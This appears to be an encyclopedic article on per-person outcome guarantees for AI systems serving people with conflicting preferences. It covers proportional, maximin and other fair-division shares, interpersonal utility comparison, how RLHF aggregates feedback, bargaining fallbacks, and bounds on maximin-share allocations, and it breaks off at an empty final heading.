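# Per-person outcome guarantees for AI systems serving populations with conflicting preferences

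## Conflicting preferences and the idea of a guarantee for each person

A per-person outcome guarantee is a promise that each person a system serves will end up with at least a certain minimum, measured by that person's own preferences. The idea comes from two fields older than modern AI. Fair division studies how to split goods among people who value them differently, and social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. Both are relevant to AI systems that help ration scarce things, such as donated food or kidneys for transplant, and to language models, since one model answers many people who disagree about what a good answer is.

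The main alternative to such a guarantee is to maximize a total. Each person's *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for her, judged by her own preferences. The designer adds up these numbers and has the system choose the outcome with the largest sum. Economists call this the utilitarian rule, and they call the sum (or the average) aggregate welfare. The sum does not show how utility is divided among people.

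### A high total that leaves one person out

Suppose an AI scheduler assigns three daily slots on a shared machine to Ana, Ben and Chloe, who value the slots as follows.

| | Morning | Afternoon | Evening | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Chloe | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The last column assumes *additive valuations*, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values. Much of fair-division theory relies on this assumption. It fails if, say, Ana needs two slots in a row to finish anything.

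The total is highest when each slot goes to whoever values it most. Ana then gets the morning and afternoon, Ben gets the evening, and Chloe gets nothing, for a total of 18. On these numbers, Chloe wants the machine at least as much as the others do, but she is flexible, so for every slot someone else values it more. If the scheduler moves the afternoon from Ana to Chloe, the utilities become 6, 7 and 4, and the total drops to 17.

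A third of 12 is 4, so in this second schedule everyone gets at least a third of what she would get with the machine to herself. That third is her *proportional share*. Guaranteeing everyone this share rules out the first schedule and, in this example, lowers the total by one unit out of eighteen.

### The four parts of a guarantee

To make "everyone gets a decent minimum" checkable, the designer has to specify who is covered, what the benchmark is, what fraction of it is guaranteed, and whether the guarantee holds on average or every time.

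It is easy to overlook whom a guarantee covers. A system's users, the people who supply its training data and the people who live with its decisions may be different groups. A designer can also promise a minimum for a group's average, so one member could do very badly while the rest do well. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) allows a floor, the lowest utility that a guarantee permits, to be set for either a person or a group.

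The choice of benchmark can change the outcome a great deal. A well-known alternative to the proportional share is the *maximin share*, the most a person can secure if she divides the items into as many bundles as there are people and receives the one she values least. In the example, it is 1 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 4 for Chloe. A schedule that gives Ana the evening, Ben the morning and Chloe the afternoon meets all three benchmarks with a total of 7, but it falls well short of the proportional share for Ana and Ben.

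A guarantee may promise only a fraction of the benchmark because giving everyone the whole benchmark is sometimes impossible. Babaioff and Grofman (2026), in *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness via Sum-of-Variances Minimization*, give the simplest case, in which two people divide an odd number of identical, indivisible goods. With 11 goods, each person's proportional share is 5.5, but the most that both can get is 5, or ten elevenths of that share. With a single good, one person gets nothing, so no fraction above zero can be guaranteed to both.

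A lottery changes that last conclusion, so it matters whether a promise applies before or after the draw. If a coin flip decides who gets the single good, each person receives her proportional share *ex ante*, meaning on average before the flip. *Ex post*, after the flip, one person still has nothing. Neither kind of promise seems enough alone. Giving all of 11 goods to a randomly chosen person is fair ex ante, because each person expects 5.5, but the loser gets nothing when she could have had five. Giving a single good to Bob outright meets the maximin share ex post, because Alice's maximin share is zero, but Alice never had a chance of getting it. Babaioff and Grofman prefer to split the 11 goods into piles of five and six and draw lots for the larger pile, which is fair in both senses. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations* (2021) makes explicit that ex ante promises also assume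 people are risk neutral. Someone who would much rather have five goods for certain than an even chance of 11 has reason to care less about the average.

An ex post guarantee holds if *u*(*x*) ≥ α × *b* for every covered person and every outcome *x* the system can produce, where *u* is that person's utility, *b* is their benchmark and α is the promised fraction. The ex ante version replaces *u*(*x*) with its expected value.

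### Dividing items, deciding for everyone, answering each user

How strong a guarantee each person can get depends on what the system allocates. When it divides items among people, different preferences make it easier to give everyone a good outcome. For example, if Ana wants morning slots and Ben wants evening slots, both can do well.

When one decision binds everyone, differences in preference can only make it harder to give each person a good outcome. If two people want opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, any fixed answer gives one of them their worst outcome. The designer can choose at random, or balance outcomes over many decisions so that the person who loses on one question wins on another. A language model that everyone uses has the same problem, because one set of parameters determines how it behaves toward all of them.

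A single system can involve both situations. Wojtowicz and colleagues use data on people's choices about who should receive a kidney. Each kidney is an item that goes to one patient, but the rule for ranking patients is a single decision that binds everyone, and the respondents' preferences are about that rule.

If a system can answer each user differently, and each answer affects only the person who asked for it, then users' preferences don't conflict, and a guarantee for each person depends on how well the system has learned what that person wants. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains how developers tailor answers without enough data to train a separate model for each user. They describe each user by a few numbers in a shared space, estimate those numbers from a handful of the user's choices, and adjust a common model accordingly.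 The survey also notes a worry that such tailoring narrows what people read and hardens their existing views, which has led to calls for limits on it. But many answers also affect people who didn't ask for them. When the system drafts a letter for a landlord, for example, the letter affects the tenant too, so a single decision again binds more than one person.

### What choices reveal about utility

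The standard way to derive these utility numbers, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses choices between lotteries. We set Ana's utility at 0 for no slots and 12 for all three. We then offer her a choice between the morning for certain and a lottery that gives her all three slots with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. If she is indifferent at *p* = ½, the morning is worth 6. If her choices satisfy a few consistency conditions, the same procedure gives a number for every outcome.

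But the 0 and the 12 were arbitrary. If the scale had run from 20 to 100, the morning would have scored 60, and the new numbers would predict the same choices. A person's choices therefore determine her utility only up to a change of zero point and unit. If *u* fits her choices, so does *a* × *u* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ only in zero point and unit, but we can compare them by putting both thermometers in the same water. Choices alone provide no such shared reference for comparing two people's utilities.

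People's numbers need not be on the same scale. Doubling all of Chloe's numbers, so that she values each slot at 8, changes none of her choices. But she then has the highest number for every slot, so the utilitarian rule gives her the whole machine and Ana and Ben get nothing.

Rules based on the worst-off person's utility also depend on how each person's utilities are scaled. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages tie, and the first response has the higher minimum, 2 against 1. Tripling the utilities of the half that had 1 makes the first response worth 2 to some and 6 to others, and the second worth 3 to everybody, so the second now has the higher minimum. The product of utilities, known as Nash welfare, is a partial exception. It is higher for the first response both before the change (4 against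 3) and after it (12 against 9), although this ranking can also change when somebody's zero point moves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that, in general, comparing sums requires a unit that means the same for everyone, and comparing minimums requires levels that show whether one person is worse off than another. The choices people make separately don't establish a common unit or comparable levels.

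Economists long concluded that such comparisons are impossible. Lionel Robbins wrote in 1932, "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, agrees that evidence about behavior is compatible with many rival ways of lining up people's scales, but argues that comparisons are still possible. Evidence is likewise compatible with rival translations of a foreign language, yet people still translate. A convention settles which comparison to use, either a judgment that certain states of affairs matter equally for everyone or an assumed link between utility and something observable.

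The table of slots already used a convention of this kind by setting "no slots" at 0 and "all three" at 12 for each person. Philosophers and economists often do the same more generally, giving everyone's worst outcome one score and everyone's best outcome another. The objection is that some people's best outcomes cost more than others'. Such a scale gives the same score to cheap food for a person content with it as to caviar for a person whom nothing else will satisfy, and it is far from obvious that this is fair.

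Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a common unit of utility in the structure of preferences. If, for each person, one more unit of some good always adds the same amount to her utility, whatever else she has, that good can serve as the common unit. They extend the idea to more abstract units and find that several familiar rules, including Nash welfare and the sum of utilities rescaled to a common range, amount to adding up utilities, with each rule using a different unit. Often more than one unit fits the same preferences, and the planner has to choose between them on other grounds.

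A guarantee avoids part of this problem because it needs no common unit. Doubling Chloe's numbers also doubles her benchmark, so any schedule that gave her a third of her total before still does. But a guarantee does need a zero point. If we add 12 to her total for every schedule, she has 12 with no slots and 24 with all of them. A third of 24 is 8, so she now meets the guarantee with no slots. When a system divides items, receiving nothing is a natural zero. When it makes one decision for everyone, somebody has to pick the zero, perhaps each person's worst outcome or what she could expect from a random choice. Promising everyone the *same* fraction is also a value judgment, though a more modest one than setting a full exchange rate between people's satisfactions.

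### How RLHF pools feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models on people's preferences, resolves conflicts between those preferences implicitly. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer pools all the picks and fits one reward model, a function that gives each response a score *r*, so that the difference in scores predicts how often people prefer one response to the other. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability of preferring *y* to *z* at 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))). The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The formula ignores who made each pick. If 60 percent of the picks favor one response, the difference in scores is the same whether every annotator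 picks it 60 percent of the time or 60 percent of annotators always pick it and the rest always pick the other. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) calls fitting one score to people who disagree "an act of aggregation", but no one has to choose the rule for combining their preferences.

Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score every response separately, the scores rank responses by how often each one beats a randomly drawn rival. This is the Borda count, a voting method from the eighteenth century. Suppose six of ten people rank three answers A, B, C and the other four rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats a random rival 60 percent of the time and B does so 70 percent of the time, so B wins as a compromise that nobody ranks last. With a split of nine to one, A wins by 90 percent to 55, and the tenth person gets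 the answer she likes least. The method tends to favor compromise but guarantees no one a minimum outcome. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that it works as a Borda count even where designers meant to stay neutral about how to aggregate preferences.

Some researchers would prefer the reward to represent the sum of users' utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) bases this aim on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and that society's preferences do too. It also assumes that society treats people symmetrically and is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank outcomes by the sum of utilities. But treating people symmetrically already requires a common scale for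 their utilities, so the theorem cannot supply one.

Wojtowicz and colleagues examine how pooling preferences affects individuals. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of measurable features of a response, and that the mix of questions is the same in use as in training. Under these assumptions, a model trained by RLHF has the same average effect on each person's welfare as choosing an annotator at random for each question and giving the response she prefers. Whoever recruits the annotators therefore determines how much each kind of person counts.

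They then estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators from their choices between language-model responses and calculated how each would fare. Both RLHF and the model that maximized total welfare left some annotators worse off than if a coin flip had chosen between the responses. The utilities are estimates from a simplified model with 15 features, which assigns larger numbers to people who choose more consistently. This difference in scale does not affect whether a person is worse off than under a coin flip. When the researchers added a floor to the maximization, nobody fell below it, but average welfare dropped further the higher they set the floor.

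## What each person is promised: the choice of benchmark

Wojtowicz and colleagues compared each annotator's outcome with what a coin flip would have given her. Other benchmarks can set a higher or lower threshold for the same person with the same preferences. Most of them come from fair division or bargaining theory.

Fair-division benchmarks, called *shares*, suit systems that hand out separate goods. *Fair Shares* (Babaioff and Feige, 2022) defines a share as a number that depends only on a person's own valuation and the number of people. It likens this to a contract in which a person reports how she values the goods, and whoever divides them owes her a bundle worth at least her share, whatever the other people want. Bargaining benchmarks measure how much better an outcome is for a person than some fallback, so they also work when one decision binds everyone.

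### Six goods and three people

Suppose a system divides six goods among three people. One of them, Dana, values the goods at 10, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2. Her valuation is additive, so all six together are worth 24 to her.

With *n* people and a set of goods *M*, her proportional share is *v*(*M*)/*n*, or 24/3 = 8.

The maximin share, which the economist Eric Budish introduced in 2011, accounts for the fact that goods can't be split. It is the largest value of min(*v*(*P*₁), …, *v*(*P*ₙ)) over all divisions of the goods into bundles *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ. Dana can put the good worth 10 in one bundle and split the rest into 4 + 3 and 3 + 2 + 2, so her maximin share is 7. She can't do better, because the two bundles without the most valuable good are worth at most 14 together, so one of them is worth at most 7.

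The proportional share is higher because the good worth 10 pulls up the average, although only one person can have it. The truncated proportional share removes this effect by capping the value of each good. It is the largest *t* for which (1/*n*) × Σ min(*v*(*g*), *t*) = *t*, where the sum runs over all goods *g*. Dana's truncated proportional share is 7, because with a cap of 7 the goods are worth 7 + 14 = 21, and a third of 21 is 7. The cap matters more when one good is worth far more than the others. In an example from *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026), two people share goods worth 10, 1 and 1, and the proportional share is 6 while the truncated one is 2.

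Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2021), in *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements*, base their *anyprice share* on an imaginary market. An adversary sets prices that add up to 1, Dana has a budget of 1/*n*, and she buys the best bundle she can afford. Her anyprice share is what she can be sure of getting at the worst possible prices:

min over prices *p* of max { *v*(*S*) : *p*(*S*) ≤ 1/*n* }

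Here the adversary would price the good worth 10 just above a third, so that Dana cannot afford it, and price the others in proportion to their value. The other goods are worth 14 in total and together cost about two thirds, so her budget buys goods worth 7. The market also works when people have unequal claims. If one of two people is entitled to nine tenths of ten identical goods, dividing the goods into two bundles and taking the smaller one would give her at most five, whereas a budget of 0.9 always buys at least nine.

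For additive valuations, these benchmarks always satisfy proportional ≥ truncated proportional ≥ anyprice ≥ maximin. Babaioff and colleagues also show that the maximin share is at least half the anyprice share.

The *quantile share* compares Dana's bundle with what she might get if each good went to a person drawn at random (Babichenko, Feldman and colleagues, 2023, *Fair Division via Quantile Shares*). If *X* is her random bundle, her *q*-quantile share is the smallest *t* for which the probability that *v*(*X*) ≤ *t* is at least *q*. For Dana, a random bundle is worth 4 or less in 33 percent of draws and 5 or less in 42 percent, so at *q* = 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, her share is 5. Her proportional share, which is the average value of a random bundle, is 8. Dana only has to rank the bundles, because the quantile share doesn't depend on how much more she values one than another.

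Babichenko and colleagues also interpret a quantile share as a veto right. Six goods can go to three people in 729 ways, and at *q* = 1/*e* Dana can in effect reject the 240 that give her goods she values at less than 5. Everyone has the same quota of vetoes, and anyone who rejects a bundle must also reject every smaller bundle contained in it.

### What everyone could get if they were all alike

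Now suppose the other two people value the goods exactly as Dana does. A maximin share of 7 means that any division leaves someone with a bundle worth 7 or less, so no system can promise all three of them 8.

Babaioff and Feige show that if a system can always deliver a share to everyone, that share can't exceed the maximin share. The system must be able to deliver it even when all the people are alike, and in that case the maximin share is the most it can guarantee each of them. The proportional, truncated proportional and anyprice shares can all be higher than the maximin share, so a designer who uses one of them can promise only a fraction of it. For example, with two people and three goods worth 1 each, the truncated proportional share is 1.5, but one person gets at most one good.

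The maximin share passes this test by construction. When people differ, it may be impossible to give everyone their full share, but *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations* (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026) reports that everyone can always get at least 7/9 of it under additive valuations.

A related benchmark, the *residual maximin share*, can always be guaranteed to everyone, provided that extra goods never make a bundle worse. *Residual Maximin Share* (2026) calls a threshold *t* safe for Dana if, whenever some people leave with bundles she values below *t*, she can divide the remaining goods into bundles worth at least *t* to her, one for each person still waiting, herself included. Her share is the highest safe threshold, which is 7 in the example. A bundle worth less than 7 cannot contain the good worth 10, so if one person leaves with such a bundle, that good and others worth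 at least 8 remain. If two people leave, Dana still has goods worth at least 12.

Quantile shares also have a limit, because no fixed quantile above 1/*e* can be guaranteed for every number of people. Suppose *n* people each want just one good, no matter which, and there are only *n* − 1 goods. Someone must get nothing, yet a random bundle is empty with a probability of only (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−1), which approaches 1/*e* as *n* grows. Babichenko and colleagues proved that 1/(2*e*) is always attainable if a version of the Erdős matching conjecture, which concerns families of overlapping sets, is true. Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran (2026), in *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible*, raised the level to 1/*e* under the same condition.

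They also found a weaker version that does not depend on a conjecture. It includes each good in the random bundle with probability *c*/*n* instead of 1/*n*, and takes the quantile at *e*^(−*c*). They proved that it works for any number of people when *c* = 1/250, which gives Dana only 3, the value of her third-best good. Babaioff and Feige describe a much simpler procedure that guarantees her as much. People take turns to pick one good each, and the last person keeps whatever remains. The weaker version is more useful for goods that are valuable only in combination. Jain and colleagues give an example of such goods in which the residual maximin share is zero and theirs has the highest possible value.

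The proportional share can also be too low when valuations are not additive. If *n* people each need one of *n* identical goods and have no use for a second, everyone can get a value of 1, but the proportional share is only 1/*n*.

### Checking the promise

A promise is more useful if its recipient can check that the system kept it. The proportional share takes one addition and one division, and the truncated version is also quick to compute. Computing the maximin share is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on every case as the number of goods grows. Even for two people, it requires finding the most equal way to split a list of numbers. The anyprice and residual maximin shares are also NP-hard to compute. A computer can estimate a quantile share to any reasonable accuracy by drawing many random bundles and sorting them by value.

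Ma and colleagues prefer the truncated proportional share partly because it is easier to compute than the maximin share. It is also never below the maximin share, so if a system gives everyone a sixth of the truncated share, an auditor can confirm that everyone has at least a sixth of the maximin share without computing the maximin share itself.

The benchmark also affects how a cautious person would report her values. Babaioff and Feige consider three people sharing four goods, which one of them values at 5, 4, 4 and 2. Her proportional share is 5, so the system may give her only the first good. If she instead reports 4, 4, 4 and 3, her share is still 5, but no single good has a reported value that high. She must then get at least two goods, and even the worst pair is worth 6 to her. With a guarantee of the full maximin share, no false report can raise the value to her of the worst bundle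 she could receive. A guarantee of only a fraction of that share lacks this property, which is a drawback because a fraction is often all that a system can promise.

### From the worst outcome to the best

When a system makes one decision for everyone, there are no goods to sort into bundles. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that people who bargain over an outcome should measure it by the fraction of the possible gain that each of them receives:

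(*u*(*x*) − *d*) / (*u*ₘₐₓ − *d*)

A person's gain from outcome *x* can be measured by the fraction (*u*(*x*) − *d*) / (*u*ₘₐₓ − *d*), where *u*(*x*) is her utility from *x*, *d* is her utility if the people involved fail to agree, and *u*ₘₐₓ is the highest utility she could hope for. If *d* is the utility of her worst outcome, the fraction is her *normalized satisfaction*, which runs from 0 at worst to 1 at best. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule makes the smallest fraction across people as large as possible.

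The fraction does not depend on the unit or zero point of Chloe's utilities, so adding 12 to all of them, which undid the proportional guarantee, would change nothing here. But nobody can know what fraction the rule will deliver before seeing everyone's preferences. If everyone wants the same decision, they all get 1, but if they disagree on a yes-or-no question, any fixed answer leaves somebody at 0. To turn the rule into a guarantee, the designer has to choose a fraction in advance and show that the system can reach it.

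*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to groups that share one prediction model. In its main example, the model predicts incomes in North Dakota from age, and the fallback predicts the average income for everybody. Age can improve predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. A standard method, which minimizes the largest gap between any group's error and the lowest error possible for that group, captured 82 percent of the possible improvement for non-white workers. But it left white workers worse off than the fallback, by 74 percent of their possible improvement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gave both groups 57 percent of their possible improvement. In 73 percent of the 400 combinations of state, grouping and feature that the paper tested, one group's potential gain exceeded the other's by more than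 a quarter.

If the fallback is an available choice, the rule cannot leave any group below it, because choosing the fallback would give every group a score of zero and the rule picks the option whose lowest group score is highest. But the scores are group averages based on prediction error, so they don't show what happened to any one worker or what she wanted.

Normalized satisfaction also depends on which outcomes count as possible. Suppose the options are worth between 0 and 10 to someone, and the system picks one worth 4, so her satisfaction is 40 percent. If the designer adds an option worth −90 to her, which nobody would choose, the same outcome scores 94 percent. Designers can avoid this by choosing a fallback themselves and measuring satisfaction from there. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), on limiting the power that households feed into a grid, suggests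 a limit of zero for every household as the fallback.

### Plain gains and fixed levels

A simpler benchmark uses only the fallback, with the promise that *u*(*x*) − *d* will not be negative. This promise also holds under any change of unit or zero point. The coin flip in the annotator study is a fallback of this kind. Promising everyone a gain of at least some fixed amount, for example 3, requires a unit that means the same for all of them. John Nash's bargaining solution avoids the need for a common unit by maximizing the product of the gains, which, like Nash welfare, ranks outcomes the same way whatever unit each person's utilities have. However, it guarantees no particular gain. Han and colleagues also point out that adding new options can leave someone worse off under Nash's solution. With two parties, this cannot happen to either one under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule if the new options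 leave the other party's best outcome unchanged.

An *absolute sufficiency level* also drops the fallback and requires *u*(*x*) ≥ *s* for some level *s* that counts as enough. The moral case for it starts from the fact that every other benchmark here shrinks when there is less to share, so a person could receive a full third of the food and still not have enough. But a fixed level may be impossible to meet, as a level of 8 would be for three people like Dana. It also has no meaning until someone makes people's utility scales comparable. A designer can state the level in calories or hours of care instead, but then outcomes are no longer measured by the person's own preferences.

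| Benchmark | Dana's value | Depends only on her preferences? | Same promise if her unit changes? | Attainable if all are alike? | Easy to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional share | 8 | Yes | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Truncated proportional share | 7 | Yes | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Anyprice share | 7 | Yes | Yes | Not always | No |
| Maximin share | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
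| Residual maximin share | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quantile share, *q* = 1/*e* | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the conjecture holds | Approximately |
| Fixed fraction of normalized satisfaction | Varies with the fraction | Also on the list of outcomes | Yes | Depends on the fraction | If her best and worst outcomes are easy to find |
| No loss against a fallback | Varies with the fallback | Only if the fallback ignores other people | Yes | Yes, if the fallback is available | Once someone sets the fallback |
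| Absolute level | Varies with the level | No, the level comes from outside | No | Only if there is enough | Yes |

The table treats the number of people and the set of goods as given.

### Who sets the fallback?

The average is an uncontroversial fallback in a prediction task. An uncontroversial fallback is much harder to find for an AI system that chooses outcomes for a whole society, and a bad choice can make the promise worthless.

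One benchmark from game theory is the best outcome a person can secure on her own, whatever everyone else does. For one person among many, this is the best she could do if all the others worked together to make her life as bad as possible. One argument for this benchmark is that nearly any agreement would leave each person better off than that, so everyone has a reason to accept one. But for the same reason, the benchmark is a poor floor, since promising people so little rules out almost no agreements.

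Such fallbacks also reward threats. Suppose two people divide 10 units of utility by Nash's solution, and each gets nothing if they disagree. They get five each. If one of them can credibly threaten to leave the other at −4, the person making the threat gets seven and the other gets three, without the threat ever being carried out. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* traces the problem to how several well-known solutions calculate payoffs. The calculation divides everyone into two hypothetical coalitions, each of which maximizes its own utility minus the other's, so hurting the opposing side counts as much as helping one's own.

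Using a world without people as the fallback avoids threats, since nobody is there to make them. But it could let one person who wants nobody to exist decide the outcome for everyone. The fallback is already his favorite outcome, so any world with people in it makes him worse off. If the system may not make anyone worse off than the fallback, it has to choose the empty world.

### Kosoy's recursive proposal

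Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of AI alignment, has proposed calculating each person's fallback from the best outcomes for smaller groups. For one person, the best outcome is the one she likes most. For a larger group, the rule first finds the best outcome for every subgroup with one member fewer, in a world where the missing member does not exist. A person's fallback is the lowest utility she gets in any of these outcomes, usually in the outcome for the group without her. Nash's solution then uses these fallbacks to pick the outcome for the full group.

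Setting each person's fallback to her lowest utility across the smaller groups' outcomes ensures that there is always an outcome the whole group can agree on, because any one of those outcomes gives every person at least her fallback. Threats have no effect, because the definition doesn't depend on what people could do to each other in a dispute.

Suppose Ada gets 1 if she exists and 0 if she doesn't, and Yorick loses 1 for every other person who exists. If only Ada counts, she exists, so she gets 1 and he gets −1. If only Yorick counts, she doesn't exist, and both get 0. The fallbacks are therefore 0 for Ada and −1 for Yorick. If Ada exists with probability *p*, she gains *p* and he gains 1 − *p* relative to these fallbacks, and the product of their gains is highest when *p* is one half. With *n* people like Ada and one Yorick, each of them exists with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is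 90 percent for nine people and 99 percent for 99. Counting Yorick therefore reduces the expected number of them who exist by less than one, however large the group is. If the fallback were an empty world, none of them would exist.

This is a real improvement, but it limits the effect of hostile preferences without eliminating it. A coin flip over whether Ada exists is a strange minimum to guarantee her. Kosoy has said it might be better to discount preferences about how other people's lives should go, but has not given a rule for doing so.

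Another objection is that a calculation about real people should not start from a world in which one of them has vanished. Kosoy answers with a variant in which the missing member still exists but the smaller group's outcome ignores what that person wants. The fallback can then be worse than death for someone the others hate. Kosoy considers this version incomplete for groups of more than two, and has suggested comparing it with the ROSE point, another attempt to make bargaining less dependent on threats.

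Both versions also assume that someone can write down a utility function for every person, and both require a separate solution for every possible subgroup, which means more than a billion solutions for 30 people.

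## How much of the maximin share everyone can receive

A system can always give everyone their full maximin share if they all value the goods alike. When their values differ, each person may need a different division, and there may be no single division that gives everyone their full share. A designer therefore needs to know the largest fraction α for which an α-MMS allocation exists whatever people's values are. All the results below assume that the system knows people's true values. They also assume additive valuations, except for the results on overlapping goods at the end.

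### Two people and three people

Two people can always get their full maximin shares through *cut and choose*. Alice splits the goods into two bundles so that the worse one is as good as possible by her own valuation, and Bob takes whichever he prefers. Alice gets at least her maximin share whichever bundle he leaves. Bob gets at least his because his bundle is worth at least half of everything to him, and his maximin share can't be more than half.

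Feige, Sapir and Tauber (2021), in *A tight negative example for MMS fair allocations*, note that the same method works in a larger group if all but one person value the items the same way. Those who agree divide the items into bundles, and the remaining person chooses first. The others will accept any of the remaining bundles.

The method fails when two people need the same bundle. Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang found the first case in which no division gives everyone a full share. It has three people and twelve goods, and the loss is about one part in a million. Feige and colleagues later found a case with nine goods and a much larger loss. The goods form a three-by-three grid, and the table lists what three people, Ruth, Carl and Uma, think each good is worth, from left to right.

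| | Ruth | Carl | Uma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, 16, 23 | 1, 16, 22 | 1, 15, 23 |
| Middle row | 26, 4, 10 | 26, 4, 9 | 25, 4, 10 |
| Bottom row | 12, 19, 9 | 13, 20, 9 | 13, 20, 9 |

Each of them has a maximin share of 40. Ruth reaches it by dividing the goods into rows, and Carl by dividing them into columns. Uma needs a less regular division. Her first bundle is the top-middle and middle-left goods (15 + 25), her second is the diagonal from top right to bottom left (23 + 4 + 13), and her third is the other four goods (1 + 10 + 20 + 9).

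If the system divides the goods into rows, any row gives Ruth her maximin share. Carl and Uma both value the top and middle rows at 39 and the bottom row at 42, so each needs the bottom row to receive their share. If the system divides the goods into columns, Ruth and Uma both need the right-hand column. If it uses Uma's division, Ruth and Carl both need the bundle of two goods.

No other division works either. If we value each good at the highest number anyone gives it, the nine goods are worth 122 in total. If each bundle is worth at least 40 to its owner, it is worth at least 40 on this scale too, so no bundle can be worth more than 42. The only pair of goods worth between 40 and 42 is 16 + 26, and the other seven goods then split into 40 and 40 only as Uma would split them. Without that pair, every bundle must have three goods. The bottom-right good, worth 9, then fits only with the rest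 of its row or the rest of its column, and the other six goods can then be divided in only one way, which gives the three rows or the three columns.

Since all the values are whole numbers, somebody gets at most 39, which is 39/40 of a full share. The system can give everyone at least that much by assigning Ruth the top row, Uma the middle row and Carl the bottom row.

The example depends on very precise numbers. Three people can always get their full shares when there are eight goods or fewer. With nine goods and whole-number values, they can whenever nobody's values add up to more than 119, and in the grid each person's values add up to 120. Feige and colleagues sorted all possible cases with three people and nine goods into a finite number of classes, solved a linear program for each class, and found no loss larger than the example's.

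### The worst case for any number of people

Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang also proved that everyone can always get two thirds of a full share. Ghodsi and colleagues raised this to three quarters in 2018. In 2024 Akrami and Garg became the first to beat three quarters by an amount that doesn't shrink as the number of people grows, though that amount was less than a thousandth. Two larger improvements followed in late 2025, in *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations* (Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues, 2025) and *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations* (Huang and Zhou, 2025). Huang and Zhou verified their main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

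| Fraction of the maximin share | Decimal | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2/3 | 0.667 | Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang, 2014 |
| At least 3/4 | 0.750 | Ghodsi and colleagues, 2018 |
| At least 3/4 + 3/3836 | 0.751 | Akrami and Garg, 2024 |
| At least 10/13 | 0.769 | Heidari and colleagues, October 2025 |
| At least 7/9 | 0.778 | Huang and Zhou, November 2025 |
| Not always more than 20/21 | 0.952 | Ezra and Garbuz, September 2026 |

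The ceiling in the last row comes from a case with four people and eleven goods. Two people value the goods one way, and the other two value them another way. Everyone's maximin share is 21. Ezra and Garbuz checked all 4¹¹ divisions (about four million) by computer, and even the best left somebody with 20.

Nobody knows exactly what fraction of their maximin shares everyone can always receive, only that it lies between 0.778 and 0.952. The range is narrower for three people, who can always get 11/12 of their shares but sometimes can't all get more than 39/40. For four people, the range is 4/5 to 20/21.

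The figures for chores are similar. If a person divides a set of chores, such as night shifts, into *n* bundles so that the heaviest is as light as possible, the burden of that heaviest bundle is her maximin share. Huang and Segal-Halevi proved in 2023 that the system can always assign the chores so that nobody bears more than 13/11 of their share, or about 18 percent extra. Ezra and Garbuz found a case with four people and eleven chores in which everyone's share is 90 and somebody always bears at least 93, so no system can promise everyone less than 31/30 of their share in every case.

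### Growing populations

These ceilings come from examples with three or four people. Feige and colleagues asked whether the unavoidable loss shrinks to zero as the number of people grows. Their examples for larger groups had a loss of only 1/*n*⁴, or one part in ten thousand for ten people.

Ezra and Garbuz showed that the loss can't shrink nearly that fast. For every large enough *n*, they built a case in which somebody loses at least a constant times 1/(log *n*)². They gave each person a string of zeros and ones whose length grows with log *n*, and made each person's values depend slightly on her string. Any two strings differ in at least a quarter of their positions. They designed the goods so that everyone can get very close to a full share only if the owners of two particular bundles have almost the same string, and no two people do.

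In early November 2026, Feige and Grinberg (2026) conjectured in *Almost-MMS allocations with small agent redundancy* that the loss tends to zero, though they said they had no strong belief either way. Three weeks later, two groups independently posted proofs on the same day. *(1 − ε)-MMS Allocations* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers both goods and chores, and *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents* (Feige and Grinberg, 2026) covers goods. Two OpenAI models helped Feige and Grinberg, but the models failed to find a proof until the two researchers gave them new ideas.

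The result holds even though more people means more possible conflicts. In a very large population, many people value the most important goods in nearly the same way, and people who agree are easy to satisfy together. Both proofs use these groups to resolve the conflicts that remain.

### How large is "sufficiently large"?

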